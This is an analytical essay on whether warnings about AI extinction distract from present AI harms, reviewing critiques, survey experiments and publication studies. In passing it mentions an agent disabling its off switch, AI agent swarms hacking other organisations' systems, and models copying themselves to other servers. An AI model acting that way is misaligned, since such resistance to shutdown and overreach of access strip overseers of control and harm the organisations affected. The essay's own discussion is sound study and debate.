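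The claim about resources is that work on catastrophic risk takes money and talent that would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Bristow and colleagues report that ethics researchers see the alignment community as better organised, better at recruiting students and better at getting sympathetic people into influential positions, though some alignment researchers dispute that there is an imbalance. If the claim is true, there should be decisions that spending totals do not record, such as a foundation dropping a grant for auditing hiring software to pay for alignment research, or a graduate student joining a safety laboratory instead of doing such audits.

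Other critics think that companies use fear of extinction to avoid regulation. In the *Nature* editors' version, this fear weakens the case for rules, but The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* points out that many prominent people *calling for* regulation have ties to established AI companies. These versions predict opposite outcomes. The companies that spread fear should face fewer rules if it prevents regulation, and more if it brings rules that only large companies can afford. A critic who counts both outcomes as confirmation is making a claim that evidence can't test.

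Meta does not fit the simple version well. According to OODA Loop's *Meta's AI leaders want you to know fears over AI existential risk* (2023), influential people at Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were warning of extreme risks while their companies closed their models to public scrutiny, but Meta's AI leaders called the fears "ridiculous". If frightening the public reliably kept regulators away, Meta would have had the same reason to do it. Meta's position is still consistent with the narrower claim that fear of powerful models in the wrong hands helps companies that keep their models closed, because Meta was giving models away.

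The politics of 2026 also fit the charge poorly. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes leading opponents of AI regulation, including the investor Marc Andreessen and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who mostly play down the dangers. Andreessen called fears of existential risk overblown. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, joined Andreessen in founding a political fund that campaigns against advocates of regulation, although OpenAI's chief executive had signed the extinction statement. Leaders of one company have thus both warned of extinction and fought regulation, which fits the charge. Even so, opposition to regulation does not seem to have depended on warnings of extinction.

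The "Stochastic Parrots" response to the pause letter also objects to who gets to speak. It calls for a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering a system's outputs, artists and gig workers. It agrees with the letter that unelected technology leaders should not make the decisions, but argues that academics who depend on Silicon Valley's money cannot be trusted to make them either. If this objection is right, the hearings, advisory boards and summits on AI will be full of executives and safety researchers, with few people whom an AI system has wronged. That could happen even while spending on present harms rises, and more money would not fix it.

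### The case that Swoboda and colleagues examined

Swoboda and colleagues set out the charge as an argument with two premises. They first suppose that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- Technology executives dominate policy discussions while arguing for self-regulation.
- Companies frame public debate around future risks.
- Politicians concentrate their proposals on future systems.

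The other premise is that if talk of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from addressing the harms of today's AI. The paper examines whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. It concludes that the charge is "largely unsupported". Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, published the letter that provoked much of the criticism, so the paper's evidence deserves a close check. Some of it is thin.

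Swoboda and colleagues report that funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains the growth more simply than talk of extinction does. Fear of extinction may have contributed indirectly, because *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, which made ChatGPT, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. Even if it did, critics would still have to show that investment draws effort away from present harms, and Swoboda and colleagues reasonably reply that it could pay for work on those harms too.

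They attribute executives' prominence to the power and resources executives already had, and note that academics, politicians and others also signed the 2023 statement. But a list of signatories does not show whom ministers consult. Concern about extinction could well increase executives' influence, because their companies control the most powerful models and much of the information about them. The comparison with other industries is more persuasive. Tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products, and a company trying to avoid regulation would be unlikely to announce that its product might kill everyone.

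To show that companies do not consistently direct attention to the future, they cite Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who called biased and historically inaccurate pictures from the company's image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This shows that a company responds to embarrassment, but it is little evidence of what the company tells legislators. As a sign that OpenAI would rather restrict all discussion of harm, they also cite a complaint by whistleblowers that the company's agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. But a company could easily silence its employees about present failings while its executives talk in public about distant ones.

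Their main evidence about politicians is that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. But legislators had already spent time on that bill before he vetoed it. The example is also out of date, since California enacted a law on catastrophic risk the following year.

Swoboda and colleagues object to the step from the four effects to distraction on the ground that attention and resources are not always zero-sum. But critics need them only to be limited often enough that the focus on catastrophe takes some away from present harms. In the paper's own example of a trade-off, someone worried about present harms might give priority to removing biased and toxic text from training data, while someone worried about extinction might expect this to achieve nothing. The conclusion of the argument, as they formalise it, is only that the discourse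 distracts to some degree. They therefore come close to granting that conclusion, and their actual disagreement is about whether the distraction is large.

Critics of the crowding-out argument rely on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, which found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown. That trend refutes only the claim that interest collapsed.

The four effects are also limited to companies and politicians, so they don't cover a reader who finds bias trivial after reading about annihilation, or a student who changes fields. "Largely unsupported" is a fair judgement of the case that critics had made in the press by 2024, because they rarely offered evidence that the focus on catastrophe had displaced attention to present harms. But the paper also contains little direct evidence that this displacement did not happen.

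### What an idea's ancestry can explain

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres attack the field's foundations more directly. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, overlapping movements whose members tend to expect technology to transform or replace humanity. In a 2024 paper, published in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Ahmed's study of the safety community, they argue that the ambition to build artificial general intelligence (a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do) has roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that discriminatory attitudes came with it.

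Bristow and colleagues report two replies from both inside and outside the alignment community. One is that the acronym lumps together different ideas. The other is that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else the people who first worried about it believed. Judging a claim false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. For example, an agent that values only its task has a reason to disable its off switch, even if a eugenicist was the first to point this out.

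Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, but nobody can properly test the safety of a system intended to do everything. This objection does not depend on the history of eugenics, and it deserves to be taken seriously. It applies more to companies that promise safe general intelligence than to people who fear it.

An idea's origins can also affect how much agreement about it should count as evidence. Agreement among a hundred researchers is strong evidence if they reached their conclusion separately, but much weaker if they reached it after reading the same few books and joining the same forums. The books may still be right. This is a better use of the history than the charge of eugenics, because readers can use it to judge how far to discount the opinions without dismissing the arguments.

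History can also explain which problems people choose. Bristow and colleagues describe the alignment agenda as mainly utilitarian, concerned with the interests of the greatest number, including future generations. They describe the ethics agenda as egalitarian or prioritarian, giving special weight to people who are already badly off. Two researchers with these different values could agree on every probability and still choose different problems. Critics add that wealthy people have less to fear from a biased benefits system than from a disaster that spares nobody, so a field full of them will find the disaster more pressing. That may well be true of some researchers, but explaining why a person chose one problem does not show that the other lost a researcher, since that person might otherwise have gone into finance.

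### Worrying about two things at once

Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replied to the *Nature* editorial twice. In the first reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), Price and Matthew Connelly, then the centre's director, called it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about two things at once, as though they had to stop walking to chew gum. This answers the claim that people cannot worry about both problems, but it doesn't help a foundation that has only one grant to give. In his later article, Price dropped the joke and conceded that time and money are finite, so people have to make choices.

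Price's main argument is that people who want to set aside a risk of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof, because wrongly dismissing it would be the worst mistake of all. Emergency rooms similarly test many healthy people with chest pain because sending home one heart attack victim would be much worse. Criminal courts accept some mistaken acquittals because they regard convicting an innocent person as worse. Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to meet the burden of proof for dismissing extinction risk.

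This is a good reply to an editorial that told people to stop talking about the subject. It is less useful for setting a budget. The emergency room's rule justifies a cheap test for everyone with chest pain, but not keeping them all in intensive care. Similarly, a low bar for taking extinction seriously doesn't settle how much to spend on it, or how much of that money should come from work on harms that nobody doubts.

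Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the review that traced many of AI safety's roots to engineering, questions the division between catastrophic risk and present harms. She distinguishes decisive existential risk, in which a very powerful system causes a sudden catastrophe, from accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, weaken institutions until a shock they would once have survived causes a collapse. Price and Connelly give the example of algorithms that keep people hooked on their phones. If these are contributing to a mental health crisis, society will cope worse with every other threat.

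If Kasirzadeh is right, work on some, but not all, present harms is also work on existential risk. For example, a loan algorithm may discriminate against a small minority undetected and never weaken a country's institutions, but it would still be unjust. A funder who cared about present harms only because they might lead to collapse would rank that one near the bottom. It is also hard to predict which kinds of decay will lead to collapse and which ones societies will endure, so it is at least as hard to assign probabilities to accumulative scenarios as to sudden ones.

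Kasirzadeh shares some of the critics' worries. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025), she argues that letting one extreme scenario dominate may persuade the public that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and may make practical lawmakers wary of anything that sounds like science fiction. Talk of extinction would then harm every kind of AI regulation, including the kind that people who warn of extinction want. She would still consider unlikely catastrophes but focus on measurable failures, so that legislators could regulate without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

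The two camps also share some remedies. Bristow and colleagues find that both blame competitive pressure and a lack of accountability, and support many of the same policies. The pause letter and the "Stochastic Parrots" authors both asked for ways to identify synthetic media. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that addressing current problems could also help prevent extinction. Where a single rule serves both purposes, such as a duty to report serious failures, the conflict over resources largely disappears, but it remains where the work is specialised. Testing whether a model can copy itself to another server does not help someone rejected by a hiring program, and auditing the hiring program would not detect self-copying.

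Some people who work on extinction risk fear that present harms will crowd out their own subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky told Albergotti, for *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (2024), that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI grant fair loans are different projects and need different names. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also wanted more precise terms. Albergotti also describes a worry that if "safety" covers arguments about diversity in generated images, American conservatives may dismiss all of it as "woke AI", including work on biological weapons. Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want the broad definition, expect it to bring more people to the work, but they did not have to account for voters who dislike some of what it includes.

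There are signs that catastrophic risk can also lose attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* reports that policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 summit in Paris, and supports the shift on the grounds that resources are limited and other risks are more urgent. Time at a summit really is scarce, but the shift does not show that present harms gained the time that extinction lost. The claim that present harms crowd out catastrophe therefore needs better evidence, for the same reason as the claim that catastrophe crowds out present harms.

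### Sincere, wrong and counterproductive

After Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published a more interesting version of the charge in their newsletter, Normal Tech. Two years earlier, they had argued against basing policy on extinction probabilities. They think the warnings of imminent extinction are sincere rather than a corporate trick, but wrong and counterproductive to AI safety. This version avoids the main weakness of the shield charge because they don't have to show that anyone is lying.

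Narayanan and Kapoor begin by conceding that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. In 2019, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. Since the 2009 flu pandemic, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations, most of which governments never carried out. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that voters reward spending on relief but not on preparation. They think cybersecurity is in an even worse state, and they give effective altruists credit for championing preparedness.

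Narayanan and Kapoor object to how extinction came to dominate the news. Gallup finds that only about half a percent of people name AI or advancing technology as the most important issue, though many more express concern when a pollster asks about it directly. The news that swarms of AI agents had hacked into other organisations' systems that summer got a few headlines, while Coxon's prediction of human extinction got far more. Narayanan and Kapoor think this shows a media environment that favours existential risk over better-grounded dangers.

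But their own account of the episode is poor evidence of crowding out. They explain the limited coverage of the hacks by saying that most people care little about AI, that hacks are in the news every day, and that this one did no known harm to ordinary people. All of these reasons applied before Coxon resigned. The well-grounded story about the hacks had already failed to attract much attention when the extinction story appeared, so the extinction story can hardly have taken that attention away. It may even have drawn some attention back to the hacks, since Texas Public Radio's guide to the debate after his resignation described them too, and some of its audience presumably learned about them there.

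The concession about pandemics causes a similar difficulty. If years of careful, well-supported warnings produced so little preparation, it is hard to believe that alarming warnings are the obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor say they sympathise with people who want to "ratchet up the rhetoric" for this reason, and ask whether louder warnings lead to better policy. So far, the clearest result of Coxon's warning is that, according to Texas Public Radio, it prompted Anthropic's chief executive and others to call for a slowdown. Whether a slowdown would be better policy depends on whether the danger is real.

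Narayanan and Kapoor explained why they expected bad policy in an earlier paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, published in their previous newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They argued that drastic measures to control superintelligence will make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology, comparable to electricity or the internet. For example, a licensing system that left a few companies in charge of the strongest models would increase the inequality that such technologies tend to produce anyway.

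The best answer starts from the "if" in that argument. Narayanan and Kapoor describe normal technology as their median expectation and did not try to assign probabilities to the alternatives. Disaster planners need to know about outcomes far from the median. Most years have no pandemic, but Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to prepare for one. They would reply that pandemics have a known cause and a long history, while the path to extinction by AI is speculative. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes that anyone can mark off a class of "speculative" risks and then give it low priority. The boundary does seem to move. Narayanan and Kapoor now say that agent swarms "taking over the entire internet", a possibility Anthropic's Dario Amodei had raised, is not obviously impossible and deserves study.

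Narayanan and Kapoor's advice about remedies is stronger than their account of the news. They think AI amplifies weaknesses societies already have, so they favour resilience. Better disease surveillance and sturdier computer networks would be worth having whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, whereas a limit on training helps only if the models themselves are the danger. Someone who gives superintelligence even a modest probability can accept all of the spending on resilience and still want the limit, because sturdier networks might not stop a system that is better at finding weaknesses than people are at repairing them. That person's remaining disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor is over how much society would lose from the limit if the danger turned out not to exist.

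## Survey experiments on public concern

In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested the distraction hypothesis in survey experiments with 10,800 people and found no consistent support for it. The psychological theory behind the hypothesis predates the debate over chatbots, and most of the evidence on it concerns climate change.

### The finite pool of worry

In *What Shapes Perceptions of Climate Change?*, the psychologist Elke Weber (2010) describes the theory that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that when they worry more about one risk they worry less about others. She and two colleagues had tested it on Argentine farmers, who made planting decisions in two imagined scenarios and rated several worries from 0 to 10. The second scenario included a forecast of unfavourable weather. The farmers' worry about the climate rose, but their worry about Argentine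 politics fell, although the political risk was the same in both scenarios.

Weber also cites polls from the financial crisis, in which the share of Americans who called climate change a "very serious" problem fell from 47% in April 2008 to 35% in October 2009. Grist's *Google searches for global warming go down when unemployment rises* (2010) similarly reports that when unemployment rose in a California county, fewer residents named the environment as the most important policy issue. That kind of question exaggerates the effect because respondents can name only one issue, so a newly unemployed person might switch to the economy while worrying about the climate as much as ever.

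The COVID-19 pandemic provided a better test. For *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people considered climate change as serious as before. The average rating on the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" had dropped by more than half, from 0.145% to 0.064%.

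Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found the same split in the United States, Italy and China. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, they report that attention to climate change fell as attention to the pandemic grew, but worry about climate change did not fall. They conclude that people may have a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

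Other studies have found different results. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews research that found a small drop in climate concern in Norway during the pandemic and a rise in several other European countries. It also describes large survey experiments in which merely mentioning COVID-19 or Russian military aggression reduced Europeans' support for climate policy. The experimental result matters for the AI dispute because critics care about political support as well as worry.

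*Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes a rival theory, affect generalisation, which predicts that worry about one threat spills over into others. Spillover seems more plausible between two AI risks, for which the same companies are responsible, than between a virus and the climate. A reader who learns that these companies may lose control of their systems also has a reason to trust them less with hiring decisions.

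### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) compared four groups. One read five headlines with short lead texts about existential risks, another read five about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about the benefits of AI, and the control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone or political slant would not affect the answers.

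The experiment ran three times on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money, with samples balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1 took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, Study 2 in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 in June with 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one study.

The questions changed between studies. In Study 1, people rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a given problem. Hoes and Gilardi called this measure "capability", but came to suspect that it mixed up how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In Study 2 they therefore asked separately how likely the harm was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) had done the same for 18 risks in a survey of experts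 and American voters. Study 3 included all three measures.

The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. A *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Effect | *p* | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
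| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | <0.005 | 0.01 |
| Existential risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | <0.005 | <0.005 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Immediate risks: capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Immediate risks: likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
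| Immediate risks: impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | <0.005 | 0.051 |
| Immediate risks: impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

As expected, people who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. For immediate risks, six of the seven estimates are positive, including the only one that is clearly significant after adjustment. If anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more worried about present harms. But the significant estimate came from the capability question, which Hoes and Gilardi had come to distrust, and the rise was smaller in Study 3.

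In Study 3, people also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the two about equal in impact. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that people are much more concerned about immediate risks. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objects that the ratings show only which risks people consider more likely.

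The equal scores for impact are strange, because almost anyone who thought about it would consider a catastrophe for humanity worse than biased decisions. Perhaps many participants gave every serious harm a high score. If so, the scale is too coarse to show how people compare harms of very different sizes.

### The drop in Study 2

One estimate is in the direction critics fear. In Study 2, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. If present harms come to seem trivial beside extinction, the effect would appear in this rating.

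Whether the drop is statistically significant depends on the adjustment for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses before collecting their data. If none of the 69 effects were real, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four "significant" results by chance, on average. An adjustment raises the *p*-values to allow for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each *p*-value by the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi evidently used a milder one, because a *p*-value of 0.27 became 0.56, whereas Bonferroni would have raised it to 1. The adjustment raised the *p*-value for the drop in Study 2 from below 0.005 to 0.051, just above the conventional limit of 0.05.

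A difference of 0.001 should not matter much. The adjustment also makes real effects harder to detect. That tradeoff is worthwhile when researchers want to claim they have found an effect, but Hoes and Gilardi mainly claim that an effect is absent, so the stricter standard makes their conclusion easier to reach.

Study 3 gives a better reason to doubt the drop, because its larger sample showed a small rise of 0.11. Its published *p*-value implies a 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well) from about −0.2 to +0.4. The same calculation for Study 2 gives roughly −0.7 to −0.1. The two ranges barely overlap, but a true drop of about 0.15 would fit both. The average would fall by that much if one reader in seven lowered their rating by one point and the rest did not change theirs.

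The studies' results may also differ for reasons other than chance. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, but none in Study 3 were. Participants in Study 3 also rated all the statements, in random order, whereas earlier participants rated only one of each kind. Many people in the control group must therefore have read several statements about existential risk before rating immediate harms. This would have made them more like the group that read the headlines, which could have hidden part of an effect.

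Hoes and Gilardi say they did not find consistent evidence of distraction, which is weaker than showing that there is none. To show that, researchers would normally choose in advance the smallest drop that would matter, then check whether their confidence intervals exclude it. The intervals implied by Study 3 exclude drops of more than about 0.2 points on each of the ten-point scales. For this kind of exposure, the results therefore settle the question if only a drop of half a point would matter, but not if a tenth of a point would.

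The article's title is therefore a little too strong. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

### What five headlines can show

Participants read the headlines once and answered soon afterwards. Critics worry about years of coverage, which might have a larger effect than a single reading, or a smaller one if readers get used to it. The experiments also predate the agent incidents of 2026 and the warnings by laboratory staff that September. A reader who found extinction far-fetched in 2024 may take the same headline more seriously now, and a warning that people believe can do more either to distract them from present harms or to raise their concern about those harms. Prolific respondents may also differ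 from the wider public, though random assignment means that such differences cannot explain a gap between the groups.

The choice of control group matters more. A comparison with people who read no headlines measures the effect of hearing about extinction instead of hearing nothing. Testing the complaint that extinction stories displace other stories in the news requires a comparison with people who read about immediate risks. The experiments included such a group, but the estimates in the article's main text do not make that comparison. According to the LessWrong post, the published chart shows that existential headlines raised concern about immediate harms at least as much as headlines about those harms did. If that is right, even replacing one story with the other would do little damage to public concern. But this is one blogger's reading of a chart, and the post goes too far in calling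 the findings "rather definitive".

A survey also has trouble detecting people who have stopped thinking about a problem, because asking about it reminds them. Psychologists have found that even briefly drawing people's attention to an environmental risk makes it seem more frightening. One of these psychologists, Leaf Van Boven, warns in CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* (2020) that a risk seems less dangerous when people are not paying attention to it. This could explain why the pandemic reduced the number of tweets about the climate but not the worry that people reported, since the questionnaire would remind them of it. Similarly, a person who read only about extinction might forget about biased hiring software until Hoes and Gilardi asked about it.

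Stated concern also does not always lead to sustained action. Weber describes a "single action bias" among farmers who worried about global warming. They tended to make one change, such as irrigating their fields or insuring their prices, and then stop, apparently because one step relieved the worry. A citizen who signs a petition against superintelligence might likewise feel that they have done their part about AI, while still telling a pollster that discrimination is serious. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants whether they would support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, and asked others about AI policies, but their main text covers only the ratings of capability, likelihood and impact.

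Arvind Narayanan, who later co-wrote the argument that extinction warnings are counterproductive, responded to the paper by saying he had been wrong to fear distraction, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. In remarks quoted in the LessWrong post, he distinguishes the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy. He thought the fear had proved mistaken there too, because the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, despite their reluctance to work together. This is an informed judgement about politics that the experiments neither support nor undermine. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accepting the result for individuals but leaving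 open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulation.

A commenter on the LessWrong post points out that even if stories about extinction don't reduce concern about present harms, stories about present harms might still reduce concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about immediate risks, and its responses could provide evidence on this, but the article's main text gives no estimate of the effect.

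### Which warnings move people to act

A different problem for people who want the public to take extinction seriously is that the subject doesn't seem to motivate many people. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to do something about AI, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers, who work at the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, accept that AI could cause human extinction.

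The survey used three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. Respondents have to choose even if they consider every message important, so this method separates messages that would all score high on an ordinary rating scale.

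Jobs scored highest on average, followed by children, and existential risk scored lowest. The abstract says that existential risk came last "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-to-last of the six themes for most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This finding is about persuasion and does not show whether messages about extinction distract people from other harms. Every respondent saw messages on many themes, and Trippenbach and colleagues did not measure whether reading about extinction changed anyone's concern about jobs. The scores are also relative, so a theme can come last even if it would persuade many people on its own. A message that fails to get anyone to sign a petition could still leave people feeling that smaller problems are pointless, while people who join a mass protest because of a message could then demand action on deepfakes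 as well.

The test does suggest a different problem with warning about extinction. If campaigners have a limited number of chances to address the public, each message about extinction takes the place of one that would have moved more people. Trippenbach and colleagues advise campaigners to start with everyday harms and then press for measures such as independent audits and testing before release, which could also reduce catastrophic risks. They admit that such a campaign might instead end in shallow fixes, such as age limits on chatbots.

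Their results do not fit a simple contrast between present harms and catastrophe. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, a catastrophic risk, did moderately well, but people picked messages about inequality and mental health, like those about existential risk, as least persuasive more often than as most persuasive. Each theme also had only three messages, which is few for judging a whole theme. One mental health message, about a chatbot therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average. Without it, the theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as most and least persuasive almost equally often.

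When surveys ask about each worry separately, the levels of concern are much closer together. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. They also report that in various polls, around 60% of people express concern about losing control of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans, 71% were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work and 77% that it could cause political chaos.

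The similar figures for jobs and loss of control are compatible with extinction coming last in the message test, because most people will say they are concerned about almost any serious danger a pollster names, but far fewer would give up an evening to do something about it. In the five-country survey, people who had not been prompted ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Worry about AI appears to be widespread but shallow, so a pollster can show either that the public fears extinction or that it cares much more about jobs, depending on the format of the question.

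Internet searches are a rough measure of what interests people when no pollster is asking. Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even around the 2023 open letter and the Bletchley Park summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots, including that of the teenager Adam Raine. They caution that search figures are volatile and do not reliably predict lasting political engagement. Still, a present harm drew public interest after more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that those warnings had exhausted people's concern.

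## Publication studies of safety and ethics research

If safety research displaced ethics research, the published record should contain fewer ethics papers than the field's earlier growth would have produced, or show researchers moving from ethics to safety. Two detailed comparisons of the fields set out to measure how separate they are and where they overlap, not displacement.

### Who writes with whom

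Roytburg and Miller gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of the conferences covered machine learning or language processing, and three specialised in AI ethics or security. They searched the papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, the safety list wrongly flagged 41% of unrelated papers and the ethics list 56%, so they had a language model reject papers whose main topic was neither field, which left 6,442 papers.

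The keywords then determined each paper's field. Papers matching only safety terms counted as safety (2,874), those matching only ethics terms counted as ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. This test is crude because "explainability" and "validation" are on the safety list. A study that explains rejected loan applications could therefore count as safety research, or as mixed if it also mentions fairness metrics.

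Roytburg and Miller's main measure is homophily, the tendency to work with people like oneself. They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, then calculated the share of links that join authors from the same field. Among authors with at least two papers, that share was 83.1%. To test whether chance could explain this, they kept the links and shuffled the field labels among the authors 1,000 times. With two groups of similar size, shuffled labels should match about half the time. The real figure was far outside the range that chance would produce.

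Roytburg and Miller describe the 83.1% as the share of collaborations between authors who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But someone who has written only safety papers cannot have written one with someone who has written only ethics papers, so the figure would be 100% among strictly exclusive authors. They must have either sorted some mixed authors into the field they leaned towards or used a looser definition of "exclusive". They count 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, as mixed, so the field doesn't look cleanly split in two, although the keywords may exaggerate the number of mixed authors.

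Some homophily is also built into the method, because a joint paper helps determine the label of everyone who wrote it. Suppose two authors each write three papers, including one together, and a coin toss decides the field of every paper. If each author's label is the field of most of their papers, the two labels will match 62.5% of the time, even though neither author prefers colleagues from their own field. Shuffling the labels removes this effect, so comparing the real labels with shuffled ones makes the preference look stronger than it is. This effect probably doesn't account for the whole gap between 50% and 83%.

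The finding about bridges between the fields is weaker. According to the abstract, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of bridging connections, but the detailed results give this figure for authors. The 5% of authors with the most collaborators lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authorship between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4%. A few prolific people connect the network regardless of how researchers are labelled, so the concentration is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

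Distances between authors also give a mixed picture. A chain of five links or fewer connects 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. But it connects only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors, so ethics authors are slightly further from one another than from safety authors, which makes it hard to call the divide a schism.

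Even a complete separation between safety and ethics research would not show that one was displacing the other. Two fields that never collaborated could both grow, and one could absorb the other by collaborating with it. Roytburg and Miller decline to judge the crowding-out claim, but they say that separate departments and funding streams sustain the divide. If they are right, it would be harder for safety research to take money from ethics research, though the two could still compete for students.

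### What the two fields study

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of 3,550 papers in March 2026. Their ethics collection has 1,770 papers published at the two main ethics conferences, AIES and FAccT, since both began in 2018. Safety has no equivalent conference, so their safety collection of 1,780 papers combines the 383 from their 2025 review with 1,397 from the websites of 35 laboratories and other groups, including OpenAI and MIRI, and from individual researchers.

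The totals are therefore nearly equal by an accident of sampling. Neither they nor the almost equal counts in Roytburg and Miller's study show that the fields are the same size. AIES and FAccT supplied 1,349 of the papers Roytburg and Miller kept, and without those two conferences their ethics total might have fallen by nearly half.

One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned up to three risks and three remedies to each paper. The table shows some of the labels, with the number of times each occurs.

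| | Ethics | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Common risks | Biased automated decisions (843); poor measures of fairness (319); wrongly encoded values (195) | Poor modelling choices (282); robots and other physical systems (154); wrongly specified goals or rewards (145) |
| Less common risks | Job losses and wage polarisation (15); deepfakes and other impersonation (12); psychosis or suicidal thoughts after using AI (5) | Resistance to shutdown (34); biological, chemical and nuclear weapons (21); political destabilisation and coups (20) |
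| Common remedies | Finding the sources of bias (453); fairness metrics (370); design with affected communities (290) | Coping with unfamiliar data (217); improving the science of evaluation (203); benchmarks and test environments (177) |

Most of the safety work is ordinary engineering, even though the collection draws on groups that worry about extinction. The ethics papers are just as lopsided. They focus heavily on bias and rarely discuss deepfakes, so their number is a poor measure of research on present harms as a whole. Researchers in computer vision and security also study how to detect deepfakes, and neither collection covers most of their work. But if the ethics conferences neglected deepfakes, it is hard to blame that on safety papers published elsewhere.

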